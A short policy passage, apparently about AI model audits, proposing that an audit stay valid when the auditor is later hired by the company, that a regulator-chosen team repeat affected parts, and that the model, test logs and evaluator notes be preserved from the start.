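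An audit should remain valid if the company later hires the auditor, because otherwise a company could cancel a damaging report by hiring the person who wrote it. The Sarbanes-Oxley rule avoids this problem by restricting only the audit firm's next audit, but it does little about findings that someone has already softened. A better condition would keep the original report public and require the company to pay for a second team, chosen by the regulator, to repeat the parts the new employee had worked on. The company would also have to keep the model, the test logs and the evaluators' notes from the day the first audit began, because nobody knows then which evaluators will leave.
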